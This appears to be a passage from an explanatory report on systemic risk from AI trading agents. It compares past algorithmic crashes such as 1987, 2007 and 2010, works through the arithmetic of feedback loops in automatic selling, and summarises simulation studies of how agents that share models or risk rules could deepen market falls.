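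Returns moved together slightly less among the disclosing advisers' funds, but the difference could be due to chance. For two funds whose returns would otherwise correlate at 0.70, the estimate implies a correlation of about 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.50 to 0.72. This interval accounts for all of an adviser's funds sharing a label. If the calculation treated each fund as separate evidence, the interval would exclude any increase in correlation. Ross and colleagues' results need a similar allowance because their pairs of models overlap.

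Meng and Chen also measured, for three periods of market stress, how heavily other funds in the same group were selling the shares each fund held. This overlap was higher among disclosing advisers' funds by 1.6 percentage points in March 2020, 4.1 in August 2024 and 3.3 in April 2025. None of these differences is statistically significant. The study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about six points or more, so it could easily have missed a real increase of four.

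The results also depend on which language model classifies the brochures. Meng and Chen had another model, Qwen3-235B, apply the same rule to the 365 brochures that mentioned AI-related terms, and its labels matched the original ones for only 68 per cent of them. With the new labels, the lower comovement among disclosing advisers became statistically clear, and the difference in selling in April 2025 changed from positive to negative.

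Better labels alone would not settle whether shared models make funds trade alike. The brochures don't show when an adviser started using AI, which model it uses, or whether a person can overrule it. Two advisers that disclose AI use may rely on different systems, and one that discloses nothing may use the same model as its competitors. The brochures are also recent, so some advisers in the March 2020 comparison may not have used AI then. The main comparison adjusts for overlapping holdings, which could hide part of the effect if AI leads advisers to buy the same shares.

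A supervisor also cannot rely on similar holdings as evidence of similar decisions. Meng and Chen found that the average similarity between large managers' portfolios rose by 67 per cent between 2013 and 2025, but by only 13 per cent without the ten largest stocks. Much of the increase therefore came from a few giant companies whose shares many managers hold.

Meng and Chen recommend that supervisors collect the date each system came into use, its model and version, its data sources, the decisions it informs and any human overrides. Order records for individual accounts would also help, since supervisors can learn little from returns and monthly holdings about who sold in the same minute. To check whether agents acted alike because they respond in the same way or by coincidence, a supervisor could also ask firms to rerun their agents on a standard set of scenarios, with the agents' real instructions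 and memories. Few firms are likely to have such results ready. Ren and colleagues looked for ten kinds of record in research on trading agents, and reruns on identical inputs were the least common.

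## Compare with past cases of similar trading algorithms

AI agents have not yet dominated any large market, so the best evidence on how a market full of similar programs behaves under stress comes from older trading algorithms. Regulators and economists have closely studied four episodes. The important details in each are what the traders had in common, who stopped taking the other side of their trades, and what ended the price move.

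### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting losses. A fund that used it sold shares as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million that must never drop below $90 million has a cushion of $10 million, and holds five times that amount, $50 million, in shares. If shares fall 10 per cent, the fund loses $5 million and its cushion halves, so it can now hold only $25 million in shares. It still has $45 million in shares, so it sells $20 million of them, regardless of why prices fell or how many other funds are selling.

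By October 1987, funds were using such formulas to manage $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to Kohli. That was roughly 2 or 3 per cent of the US market.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced the first price falls to news. A large trade deficit pushed up interest rates, and a proposed tax law hit the shares of takeover targets. Portfolio insurers then sold, and other traders who could predict the insurers' next sales sold ahead of them. On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent. That day, insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion of shares through index futures, which are contracts on the future value of a share index. These sales made up over 40 per cent of futures trading, excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. The insurers' formulas called for sales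 of $20 billion to $30 billion over a few days, but they sold only a small part of that.

The firms that made markets on the New York Stock Exchange began that Monday with at most $3 billion of buying power. Arbitrageurs, who buy futures and sell shares when futures are cheaper, had been absorbing some of the insurers' futures sales. In the early afternoon, delays in the exchange's order system made this too risky for many of them. Futures then fell far below share prices, and the gap scared off potential share buyers. The task force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". The insurers could not all sell what their formulas required at the same time, although any one of them could have done so alone.

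On Tuesday the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and prices jumped at the opening. Futures then fell 27 per cent between 10:00 and 12:15. The Chicago exchange suspended futures trading for about 50 minutes, which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points. It lost almost 100 points in the half hour after futures reopened. The fall ended that afternoon, when large companies that had plenty of money and did not follow the insurers' rule announced that they would buy back their own shares.

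The *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), by staff of the US futures regulator, the CFTC, disputed the role of the formulas. It compared trading and prices through each day and found that the insurers' heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls. Many insurers had reduced or abandoned the sales their plans called for. A week later, the Dow was only 55 points above Monday's close, although arbitrage had almost stopped. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

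This explains why prices stayed low better than it explains how they got there. The Dow lost 11.2 per cent in the last hour of Monday, opened 12.1 per cent higher on Tuesday, then fell 11.4 per cent by noon. Investors can hardly have changed their view of American companies that much three times in so few hours of trading. Most likely, news lowered prices and mechanical selling made the fall much steeper.

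In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) asked how so little selling could have moved prices so far. In their model, traders use prices to judge what shares are worth, much as Anna learned about Ben's signal from his offer. If they do not know that a sale is mechanical, they take the lower price as a sign of bad news and become less willing to buy. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* reports their estimate that insured assets worth 5 per cent of the market can set off a 30 per cent fall if nobody else knows of the insurers' plans. The economist Merton Miller thought announcing the sales in advance might have brought buyers in sooner.

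### Quantitative funds in August 2007

The funds that lost money in August 2007 held similar positions. They used computers to rank thousands of shares, bought those that looked cheap, and sold short those that looked expensive, meaning they borrowed the shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Many funds ranked shares by similar measures, and they borrowed a lot of money because the profit on each position was small.

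Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* and in a follow-up published in 2011. They did not have the funds' records, so they simulated typical strategies. One bought shares that had just done badly and sold short those that had just done well. It lost 6.85 per cent over 7, 8 and 9 August, then regained 5.92 per cent on 10 August. A fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for every dollar of its own money would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. The main share indices gave little sign of trouble on the first two of those days.

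Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. It sold the shares that similar funds owned and bought back the ones they had sold short, so they all lost money. Some then had to make the same trades to reduce their own borrowing. Khandani and Lo's transaction data also suggest that market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August, just when the funds needed someone to trade with.

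Prices recovered quickly after the rush to sell ended, but too late for funds that had already closed their positions. The explanation fits the pattern of losses well, but it relies on simulated returns, and who sold first is still a guess.

A supervisor who watched only the main index would have missed most of this. A supervisor could miss crowding by AI agents in the same way, because the agents in Kohli's simulation crowded into the same individual shares. A checker should also track how much of each share's trading comes from agents with similar holdings.

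### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a very fast, deep price fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulates US share markets, investigated the best-known one, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their official inquiry. The crash began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index.

A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall in price. It used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones, and set it to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Much of the early buying came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long.

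| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 | Worries about Greek debt had pushed the Dow down about 2.5 per cent. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | The fund company's program began to sell. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000 of them. The price fell 3 per cent. |
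| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 per cent, and waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price steadied and then began to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The program finished selling, while prices were rising fast. |

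The program sold more when trading volume rose, as if higher volume meant that the market could absorb more. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, for example, it might sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, it would sell 1,800, although no new buyers had appeared. The program finished selling in 20 minutes. The company had once sold the same number of contracts by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, which took more than five hours. High volume did not mean high liquidity that afternoon. CFTC staff figures reported by FIA, the futures industry's association, show that E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times its usual level, even as buy orders disappeared.

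In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to study how fast traders behaved. They picked out the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups together could absorb fewer than 6,000 contracts, against an order for 75,000.

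The fast traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. They did not malfunction or panic. Each kept its holdings small, as usual, and the order was too big for all of them together to absorb. Tests on ordinary days could have revealed this problem, but only if someone had added up the traders' limits and compared the total with the largest order likely to arrive.

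The fall spread to shares because arbitrageurs bought cheap futures and sold shares. Many firms that made markets in shares had set their systems to stop automatically after a large price move. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it meant that their systems stopped at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and some feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about. With so few real buyers and sellers left, some market orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares changed hands for a cent or for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

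The five-second pause ended the fall in the E-mini. Duffy (2010), speaking for the exchange, told the US Senate that the price had dropped 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second just before the pause, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. Individual shares took longer to recover, and most were back to normal by about three o'clock.

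People still disagree about how much the large order contributed to the fall. The exchange called it a legitimate hedge and noted that it was only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. But that volume includes contracts that fast traders passed among themselves, so it overstates how much buyers were willing to hold. The order was large compared with longer-term buying. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while longer-term buyers bought a net 50,000. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) found that the price fell further than would be expected from the order's size, which suggests that selling so fast made the fall worse. Another possible cause emerged later, when US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that day that he did not intend to complete. He pleaded guilty to this practice in 2016.

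The role of the fast traders is also in dispute. In an early version of their paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) wrote that these traders appeared to have made the fall worse. In the 2017 version, they say that the traders' behaviour did not change, and make no claim about cause. Both statements could be true, because behaviour that is harmless on a calm day can deepen a crash.

### US government bonds on 15 October 2014

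US government bonds, or Treasuries, are among the most heavily traded securities in the world. On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year bond fell from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent in about six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99 per cent in the next five. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so the price had jumped suddenly, and the traders who withdrew were sellers.

Staff of five US agencies examined the trading records in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but judging by past reactions, they should have moved the yield by only about 0.02 percentage points. Banks and fast trading firms had both reduced their risk in response to that morning's volatility. The fast firms offered smaller amounts but kept their buying and selling prices close together. The banks widened the gap between theirs, and for short periods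 offered almost no bonds for sale on the main electronic platforms. Depth fell to about a fifth of its usual level, while volume rose to between six and ten times normal.

The average spread in the futures market that day was 1.2 ticks (a tick is the smallest price step), compared with 1.05 on calm days. A supervisor who watched only the spread would have seen almost nothing wrong, even though an order to trade $100 million of bonds would have used up everything available at the best prices and filled the rest at much worse ones.

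The fast firms used different strategies. Some of their programs sold into the rising market, which probably helped to prevent gaps in the price. Others bought aggressively as the price rose, and accounted for most of the imbalance between buying and selling. Sometimes two programs from the same firm traded with each other. This self-trading reached 14.9 per cent of volume in the ten-year bond during the jump, compared with 5.6 per cent on the ordinary days that staff examined. Such trades would inflate a count of real trading activity, because the bonds stayed with the same owner.

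The rise ended without a pause or rescue. In the futures market, traders can see only the ten best prices on each side. As prices climbed, some large sell orders already waiting at higher prices became visible, and the price reversed at about that moment. Most of those orders never traded. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that traders reacted to seeing willing sellers.

The staff found no single cause for the jump and no unusually large trade behind it. FIA (2015) read the findings as confirmation that fast traders had continued to supply liquidity with tight spreads. That is accurate, but it omits that these traders reduced the size of their orders and that programs chased the price.

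### What algorithms do on ordinary days

Crashes are a biased sample of how trading algorithms behave, because nobody investigates the days when they work well. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 switch to updating its best quotes automatically, which began with some shares and extended to others over several months. Faster quotes help programs much more than people, so the researchers could compare shares before and after programs gained this advantage. More algorithmic trading led to narrower spreads, especially for large companies, and quotes reflected new information sooner. But share prices mostly rose that year, so the study provides little evidence about panics.

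Similar algorithms do not always cause trouble either. In *Rise of the Machines* (2014), Alain Chaboud and colleagues examined currency trading from 2003 to 2007, using records that showed whether a person or a computer placed each order. They measured similarity by how often computers traded with each other. If computers place half the orders on each side of the market, and orders meet at random, a quarter of trades should be between two computers. If the computers all want to buy at the same moment, they cannot trade with each other. They found fewer trades between computers than chance would predict, so the computers' strategies were more alike than people's. Yet they found no clear sign that this made exchange rates more volatile.

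One reason may be that many of these programs corrected small pricing errors, such as a mismatch between the euro–dollar, dollar–yen and euro–yen rates. Programs that all push a price towards the right level do no harm by acting together. People were also available to take the other side of the programs' trades, which would not be true in a market made up only of similar agents. An exchange that labels orders from AI agents could run the same test each month. If trading between agents kept falling relative to what chance would predict, the agents would be depending more on people to buy when they sold.

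*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) examines the most extreme ten-second price moves in US shares. When one share jumped or plunged, fast traders on average traded against the move and absorbed other people's orders. When several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. A firm can bear a loss in one share if its other positions are steady, but a move across many shares threatens all of its positions at once. A marketplace that tests its AI agents with only one asset in trouble could therefore greatly underestimate how fragile it is.

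### Episodes in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent case of automatic selling was in cryptocurrencies. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Within about a day, crypto exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had financed with borrowed money, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The exchanges enforced a common rule on these traders. When a trader's collateral no longer covers possible losses, the exchange's program closes the position at whatever price it can get. Those sales lowered prices and triggered more closures.

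Market makers pulled back, and some exchanges could not find enough buyers for the positions they had seized. Those exchanges then closed profitable positions too, including some that traders were using as hedges. The selling eased once the weakest positions were gone. Traders still argue over how much of the damage came from the tariff news and how much from the exchange Binance, where a token meant to be worth a dollar briefly traded at about 65 cents. That drop reduced the value of the collateral for anyone who had pledged the token.

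None of these explanations involves AI agents. US shares also fell more than 10 per cent in two days in April 2025, but that followed the announcement of tariffs much higher than investors had expected. As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have traced a crash to AI trading agents.

The lack of a known crash caused by AI agents is only weak evidence that they are safe. The agentic accounts at Robinhood are still too small to move a large market. Order records also rarely show whether a language model made the decision, so an investigator might not recognise an AI-driven crash.

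### What carries over to AI agents

Language-model agents need seconds or longer to read a page and decide, so they are unlikely to pass thousands of contracts among themselves in 14 seconds, the way the traders of 2010 did. But the earlier crises did not require that speed. The insurers of 1987 sold over hours, and the funds of 2007 over days. A slow agent can also give its order to a fast execution program, as the fund company did in 2010. That company used a common program supplied by a bank and chose only the settings. If thousands of agents chose the same settings, their slowness would offer little protection. A checker should find out what instructions an agent gives when it has a lot to sell quickly, and whether they include a price limit.

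The risk from borrowed money applies directly to AI agents. An agent that trades only with its owner's cash faces no demands from a lender, so it can wait for prices to recover, unlike the funds of 2007 and the crypto traders of 2025. But the portfolio insurers of 1987 sold because they followed a formula, though no lender forced them to. Kohli replayed the market crash of 2020 with simulated agents that held 10 per cent of the market and followed automatic risk rules, and the agents deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. That figure depends heavily on the price-impact formula and on how many agents use each rule, but the danger is the same as in 1987, and a supervisor can look for it by reading the agents' risk settings.

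The ability to read news is mostly new among trading algorithms, and it could make markets either steadier or more fragile. In 1987 traders could not tell mechanical selling from informed selling, and in 2010 market makers stopped trading partly because they feared news they had not heard. An agent that could quickly establish that nothing had happened might buy when older programs would have withdrawn. But similar agents might all act on the same false report. Simple news-reading programs may have done so in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US share prices fell about 1 per cent and recovered within minutes. Language models interpret news far better than those programs did, so past cases are little guide to how often false news would mislead them.

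Past cases are also least informative about agents that adapt. Adaptation can help, and the crash of 1987 would probably have been worse if every portfolio insurer had followed its formula. But the traders who sold ahead of the insurers were also adapting. An agent that learns others' risk rules could profit in the same way, by selling just before those rules force the others to sell. The high-frequency traders in the 2010 flash crash kept to their usual pattern, so a supervisor could have measured their limits the week before. If agents learn or receive model updates, measurements from last month may no longer hold.

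The easiest comparison to apply to AI agents is between the amount similar traders may all have to sell and the amount the remaining traders can buy. In 1987 the formulas called for sales of at least $20 billion, about seven times the buying power of the New York market makers. In 2010 the order was more than twelve times what the fast traders and market makers would hold between them. A supervisor can estimate potential sales by AI agents from their holdings and risk rules. The estimate of buying capacity should include only traders who would still buy when many prices were falling together, which excludes any market maker whose system stops automatically after a large price move.

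## Calculate how far automatic selling feeds on itself

When a price falls, measured risk rises, so agents with automatic risk rules sell. Their sales lower the price again, which triggers more sales. Comparing what similar agents may have to sell with what other traders can buy covers only the first round. The loop gain is the further price fall that automatic selling causes for each unit of price fall that triggers it. If a 1 per cent fall triggers sales that lower the price by another 0.3 per cent, the gain is 0.3.

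### Two rules that sell after a fall

An agent with a volatility target sells when measured volatility rises above the target. In Kohli's simulation, agents update their variance estimate each day by adding 94 per cent of the old estimate to 6 per cent of the day's squared price change. Suppose daily volatility has been 1 per cent, the agent's target, and the market falls 5 per cent. The new variance is 0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 5² = 2.44, so measured volatility is 1.56 per cent, and the agent has to sell 36 per cent of its shares. It would sell just as much after a 5 per cent rise, but would sell nothing if the market fell 0.5 per cent a day for a month.

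The sales can be very large if a fund has borrowed. In *Volatility-targeting strategies and the market sell-off*, Vassallo, Hermans and Kostka (2020) modelled a simple fund that spread its risk across shares and bonds and aimed for volatility of 8 per cent a year. In March 2020 it would have had to sell assets worth nearly 225 per cent of its own capital. They thought such funds had probably added to that month's price falls, but could not calculate by how much because nobody knew the funds' total size or exact settings.

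A loss limit triggers selling in response to losses. In Kohli's version, an agent halves its risky holdings once a client's portfolio is more than 15 per cent below its peak, and restores them once the portfolio is within 7.5 per cent of that peak. Other loss limits, like the portfolio insurance of 1987, sell a little more with each further fall.

### Adding up the rounds

If the gain is g and stays constant, each round of selling causes a fall g times as large as the one before. The total is

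first fall × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = first fall / (1 − g)

This is because multiplying the sum in brackets, S, by g gives the same series without its first term, so S − gS = 1. With a gain of 0.5, a 5 per cent shock leads to further falls of 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on, for a total of 10 per cent including the initial shock. With a gain of 0.8, the total is 25 per cent. At a gain of 1, every round is as large as the last, and the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it.

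An error in estimating the gain matters much more when the gain is high. Mistaking 0.2 for 0.1 lowers the predicted total from 6.3 to 5.6 per cent, but mistaking 0.9 for 0.8 lowers it from 50 to 25 per cent.

### What makes the gain large or small

Kohli's formula for the gain, slightly rearranged, multiplies four numbers:

loop gain = share × reach × response × impact

The share is the fraction of the market's total value that the agents hold, and the reach is the fraction of their portfolios that follow the rule at the same time. The response is how much of its portfolio an agent sells per unit of price fall. The impact is the percentage price fall from selling 1 per cent of the market, so it is lower in a deeper market.

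A portfolio insurer that holds shares worth five times its cushion, and has half its money in shares, has a response of (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. If share prices fall 10 per cent, it sells shares worth 20 per cent of its portfolio. The formula subtracts 1 because the price fall has already reduced the value of its shares.

For the impact, *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) cites an estimate by Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that selling one dollar of the whole stock market lowers its value by about five dollars. If agents hold 5 per cent of the market and 30 per cent of them follow the insurer's rule, the gain is 0.05 × 0.3 × 2 × 5 = 0.15, and a 5 per cent shock becomes 5.9 per cent. If they hold 20 per cent and half of them follow the rule, the gain reaches 1.

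Reuters' *Volatility-linked funds put March US stock selling spree in the rearview mirror* (2026) reports the bank Nomura's figures for funds that adjust their shareholdings to volatility or price trends. These funds managed about $1 trillion and sold a net $108 billion of shares between the start of March and early April. Gabaix and Koijen's estimate implies that selling this much, 0.2 per cent of the S&P 500's $55 trillion value, would lower the index by about 1 per cent. However, they measured lasting effects, and the immediate effect of a hurried sale can be much larger.

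### A loop gain measured in Korea

Some funds promise twice the daily return of a single share. If such a fund has $100 million, it holds $200 million of exposure to the share. A 10 per cent fall costs it $20 million, which leaves $80 million of its own money and $180 million of exposure. It must sell $20 million before the close to bring its exposure down to $160 million, twice its own money. Funds that bet against a share also have to sell after a fall, so the sales of the two kinds of fund add together.

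Woo (2026), in *The Loop-Gain Matrix*, studied Korean funds of this type, which launched in May 2026. Samsung Electronics had a loop gain of 0.24, enough to turn a 5 per cent fall into one of 6.6 per cent. But Woo attributes about 41 per cent of the variance in Samsung's price distortions at the close to funds tied to another chipmaker, SK Hynix. A supervisor who calculated Samsung's gain only from funds tied to Samsung would have missed this effect.

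When two shares affect each other, the combined gain is higher than either share's own gain. Suppose each has a gain of 0.5, and a 1 per cent fall in either one triggers selling that also lowers the other by 0.3 per cent. If both fall together, the combined gain is 0.8, so the fall is multiplied by five instead of two. In Korea the effect ran mainly from SK Hynix to Samsung, which distorted Samsung's price without raising the combined gain much. Woo found no such link between similar American funds, which had comparable amounts to trade but a far deeper market at the close. The Korean evidence covers only about three months, so the exact figures may not last.

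### Why the loop usually runs down

The calculations so far assume that twice as much selling moves the price twice as far. Under the square-root rule for price impact, moving the price twice as far takes four times as much selling. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the rule on every liquid share on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Price impact grew with order size raised to an average power of 0.489; an exact square root would be 0.5.

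One explanation is that many investors have a price in mind at which they would buy but do not post an order until the market gets close to it. As the price falls, it reaches more of these buyers, so each further sale moves the price less.

The loop gain therefore shrinks as selling grows. In this example, the first shock is 5 per cent, and selling a full day's volume lowers the price by 2 per cent under either rule:

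| Sales triggered by each 1% fall | Total fall, impact in proportion to sales | Total fall, square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of a day's volume | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| 40% of a day's volume | 25% | 8.7% |
| 200% of a day's volume | no limit | 16.5% |

If impact follows the square-root rule, the total is finite however strongly the agents react. But in every row the agents sell more than a day's volume, and Bouchaud notes that the rule is well established only in normal trading conditions and for orders much smaller than that.

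The square-root rule also describes a single large order, whereas a sell-off combines the orders of many traders. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (Maitrier and Bouchaud, 2025) starts from the observation that prices move roughly in proportion to the total imbalance between buying and selling, even though the impact of each large order grows with the square root of its size. Kohli applies the square-root rule to all the agents' orders combined, which may understate how far they move prices in a panic.

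Rising volatility also counteracts the flattening, because impact is proportional to volatility. Kohli's model includes this effect and usually remains stable. In one variation, market makers retreated further in a crisis, so each day's orders could have up to three times their normal impact. Prices in one of the three simulated markets then moved away from their underlying values without limit, so supervisors can't rely on the square-root rule to guarantee stability.

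### Tail losses in Kohli's simulation

Kohli simulated clients whose agents manage portfolios of 20 large American shares and cash. The underlying price changes are real returns from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks averaging 20 days. Half the agents have a volatility target and 30 per cent have a loss limit. The simulation represents all other investors only through the price-impact rule.

The main measure is the five-day fall in the share index that the agents cause in the worst 1 per cent of cases. It rose from 62 basis points when agents held 1 per cent of the market to 141 at 5 per cent and 216 at 15 per cent. A fifteenfold increase in the agents' market share made the fall about three and a half times as large, close to what the square-root rule implies. The index's ordinary volatility barely changed, from 19.5 per cent a year without agents to 19.7 per cent when they held 15 per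 cent of the market, so a supervisor who monitored only volatility would have missed the effect.

Kohli also simulated a traditional robo-adviser that had the same opinions and risk rules but reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered days. The agents, which checked risk daily and traded immediately, had tail losses 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's. The estimate at a 5 per cent market share was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

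Speed also mattered when Kohli replayed past crises with agents holding 10 per cent of the market. The agents added 8.6 percentage points to the 39.7 per cent fall in the 2020 crash, 2.5 points in 1998 and 1.8 in 2011. They did not deepen the final low in the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. The 2020 figure may be too high as a forecast, since the real prices already included selling by volatility-targeting funds. If AI agents replaced some of those funds, they would add less.

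### A fragility index and its test

A supervisor cannot see every agent's settings, so Kohli built an index from the agents' combined orders and public prices:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − loop gain)

Here Y is the constant from the square-root rule, σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is the typical size of the agents' combined net order as a fraction of daily volume. If Y is 1, σ is 1.2 per cent, s is 25 per cent and the gain is 0.05, the index is 63. If the gain were 0.5 instead, the index would be 120.

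To test the index, Kohli generated 240 markets with randomly chosen settings. The index came from the first half of each market's five years, and the task was to predict tail losses in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 markets and tested it on the other 80:

| Measure | Share of variation in tail losses explained |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 56% |
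| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Similarity of agents' opinions | 12% |
| Concentration of model providers | none |

The typical error was 39 basis points, against a median loss of 87, so the index is better for ranking markets than for predicting exact losses. The test markets came from the same model as the index and used the same square-root rule, so the result does not show that the index would work on real data.

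The loop gain did not improve the forecasts. Even when Kohli dropped the square-root rule and gave every agent a risk rule, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6 per cent larger. Most of the damage in these simulations therefore seems to come from many agents selling at once in response to the same shock, rather than from later rounds of selling. But Kohli estimated the gain from all trading days, and risk rules trigger few sales on quiet days, so the gain in a crisis could be higher. A supervisor should estimate it separately for days with large falls.

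### Shared rules matter more than shared providers

Kohli's main finding is that synchronised risk rules, rather than concentration among model providers, drive market-wide selling. Tail losses were similar whether the agents had independent opinions or all used one provider. When agents with stronger opinions held 5 per cent of the market, losses were lower with a single provider (144 basis points) than with independent opinions (205).

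An agent that dislikes one share usually sells it to buy another, so shared opinions distort the prices of individual shares without lowering the whole market. When Kohli let agents act more strongly on their opinions, extreme price distortions in single shares rose from 390 to 485 basis points, but market-wide tail losses stayed about the same. A risk rule, by contrast, makes agents sell part of every holding for cash.

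Provider concentration does matter when a provider makes a mistake. Kohli made agents wrongly pessimistic for five days, either at all providers or at just one:

| Agents affected | Largest fall caused, basis points |
|---|---|
| All, whatever the concentration | 122 to 128 |
| Users of a provider with 80% of agents | 105 |
| Users of a provider with 40% of agents | 67 |
| Users of a provider with 10% of agents | 19 |

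The damage rises slightly less than in proportion to the provider's share. This test also shows that opinions can cause market-wide selling when they make agents pessimistic about stocks in general.

### How much weight the finding can bear

The finding comes from one author's model, and it may not hold for agents that can sell everything because of a headline. Kohli's agents follow formulas instead of running on language models, and no trader in the simulation tries to profit from their predictable sales. Traders who did could soften a fall by buying, or deepen it by selling first.

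Kohli took the figure of 0.48 for agreement between different providers' models from the small experiment by Ross and colleagues. An error in it would matter more for crowding in single stocks than for market-wide losses, which did not rise as opinions became more similar. The proportions of agents with a volatility target or a loss limit matter more. Kohli cites research on these rules but no count of how many AI agents use them. Chance also affects the results, since the same basic settings gave tail losses of 141 basis points in one set of runs and 195 in another.

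Kohli assigns risk rules to agents regardless of their provider. But if thousands of owners ask the same model to suggest a loss limit, many may get the same number. Agents' risk rules would then become more alike as more owners used the same provider. A broker can check this by comparing the risk settings of customers who use the same model.

### Agents that sell because others might

In Kohli's model, agents sell after a rule is triggered. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory to study institutions that choose whether to run or stay in a crisis. Suppose that staying earns 1 if the market holds and loses 9 if it collapses, while running earns nothing. Running is then the better choice if the chance of a collapse is above 10 per cent. Each institution that runs raises that chance for the rest, so institutions can start a run because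 they expect one.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. AI systems process information better and faster than people, and they often use the same data, so many institutions can decide to run at the same moment. Like Kohli, they expect AI to do its damage in rare crises rather than on ordinary days. But their model has no estimates from real markets, so they cannot say how large the effect would be. Danielsson's 2026 lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, list reliance on the same few models and AI management of liquidity as separate weaknesses, and associate the second with a "faster and more vicious" crisis.

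If Danielsson and Uthemann are right, shared models could cause market-wide selling even without shared risk rules, because similar agents would decide to sell at the same time. A loop gain calculated from risk settings would not include those sales. As with herding, a supervisor should look for this behaviour first in agents that their owners have tuned for profit.

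## Test how the agents react to the same false news

Similar agents may also sell together because they all believe the same report, even without a risk rule that requires it. This may be a bigger danger than herding, since the language models that Hansen and Lee tested mostly ignored other people's trades. An evaluator can measure this danger by giving many agents the same false report in a simulated market.

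### How agreement moves a price

In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, the price changes each round by a simple rule:

new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold) / number of traders

Here δ is large in a thin market and small in a deep one. Suppose that AI agents make up a fraction s of the traders, and that each orders λ units for every dollar by which it thinks the asset is mispriced. If the other traders' orders average out to zero, the gap between price and value shrinks each round:

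next gap = (1 − δ × s × λ) × current gap

If δ is 0.1 and λ is 1.5, a market with 20 per cent agents closes 3 per cent of the gap each round and takes about 23 rounds to halve it. A market of only agents closes 15 per cent each round and halves the gap in just over four rounds. Agreement helps here because all the agents' orders push the price towards the asset's value.

If the agents all value the asset $10 too low, the price settles $10 too low, and adding more agents only gets it there sooner. Independent errors would mostly cancel out.

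In a thin market, the combined orders of even accurate agents can push the price past its target. This happens if δ × s × λ is more than 1. If the product is more than 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single asset for 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. The agents saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the asset's value. The other traders bought and sold at random, and a market maker always quoted a spread of 0.5 per cent. All the agents in a given market used the same model, and the researchers ran each setting five times.

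As agents replaced random traders, the average gap between price and value fell steadily for all three models. It was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively on mispricing, as the formula predicts.

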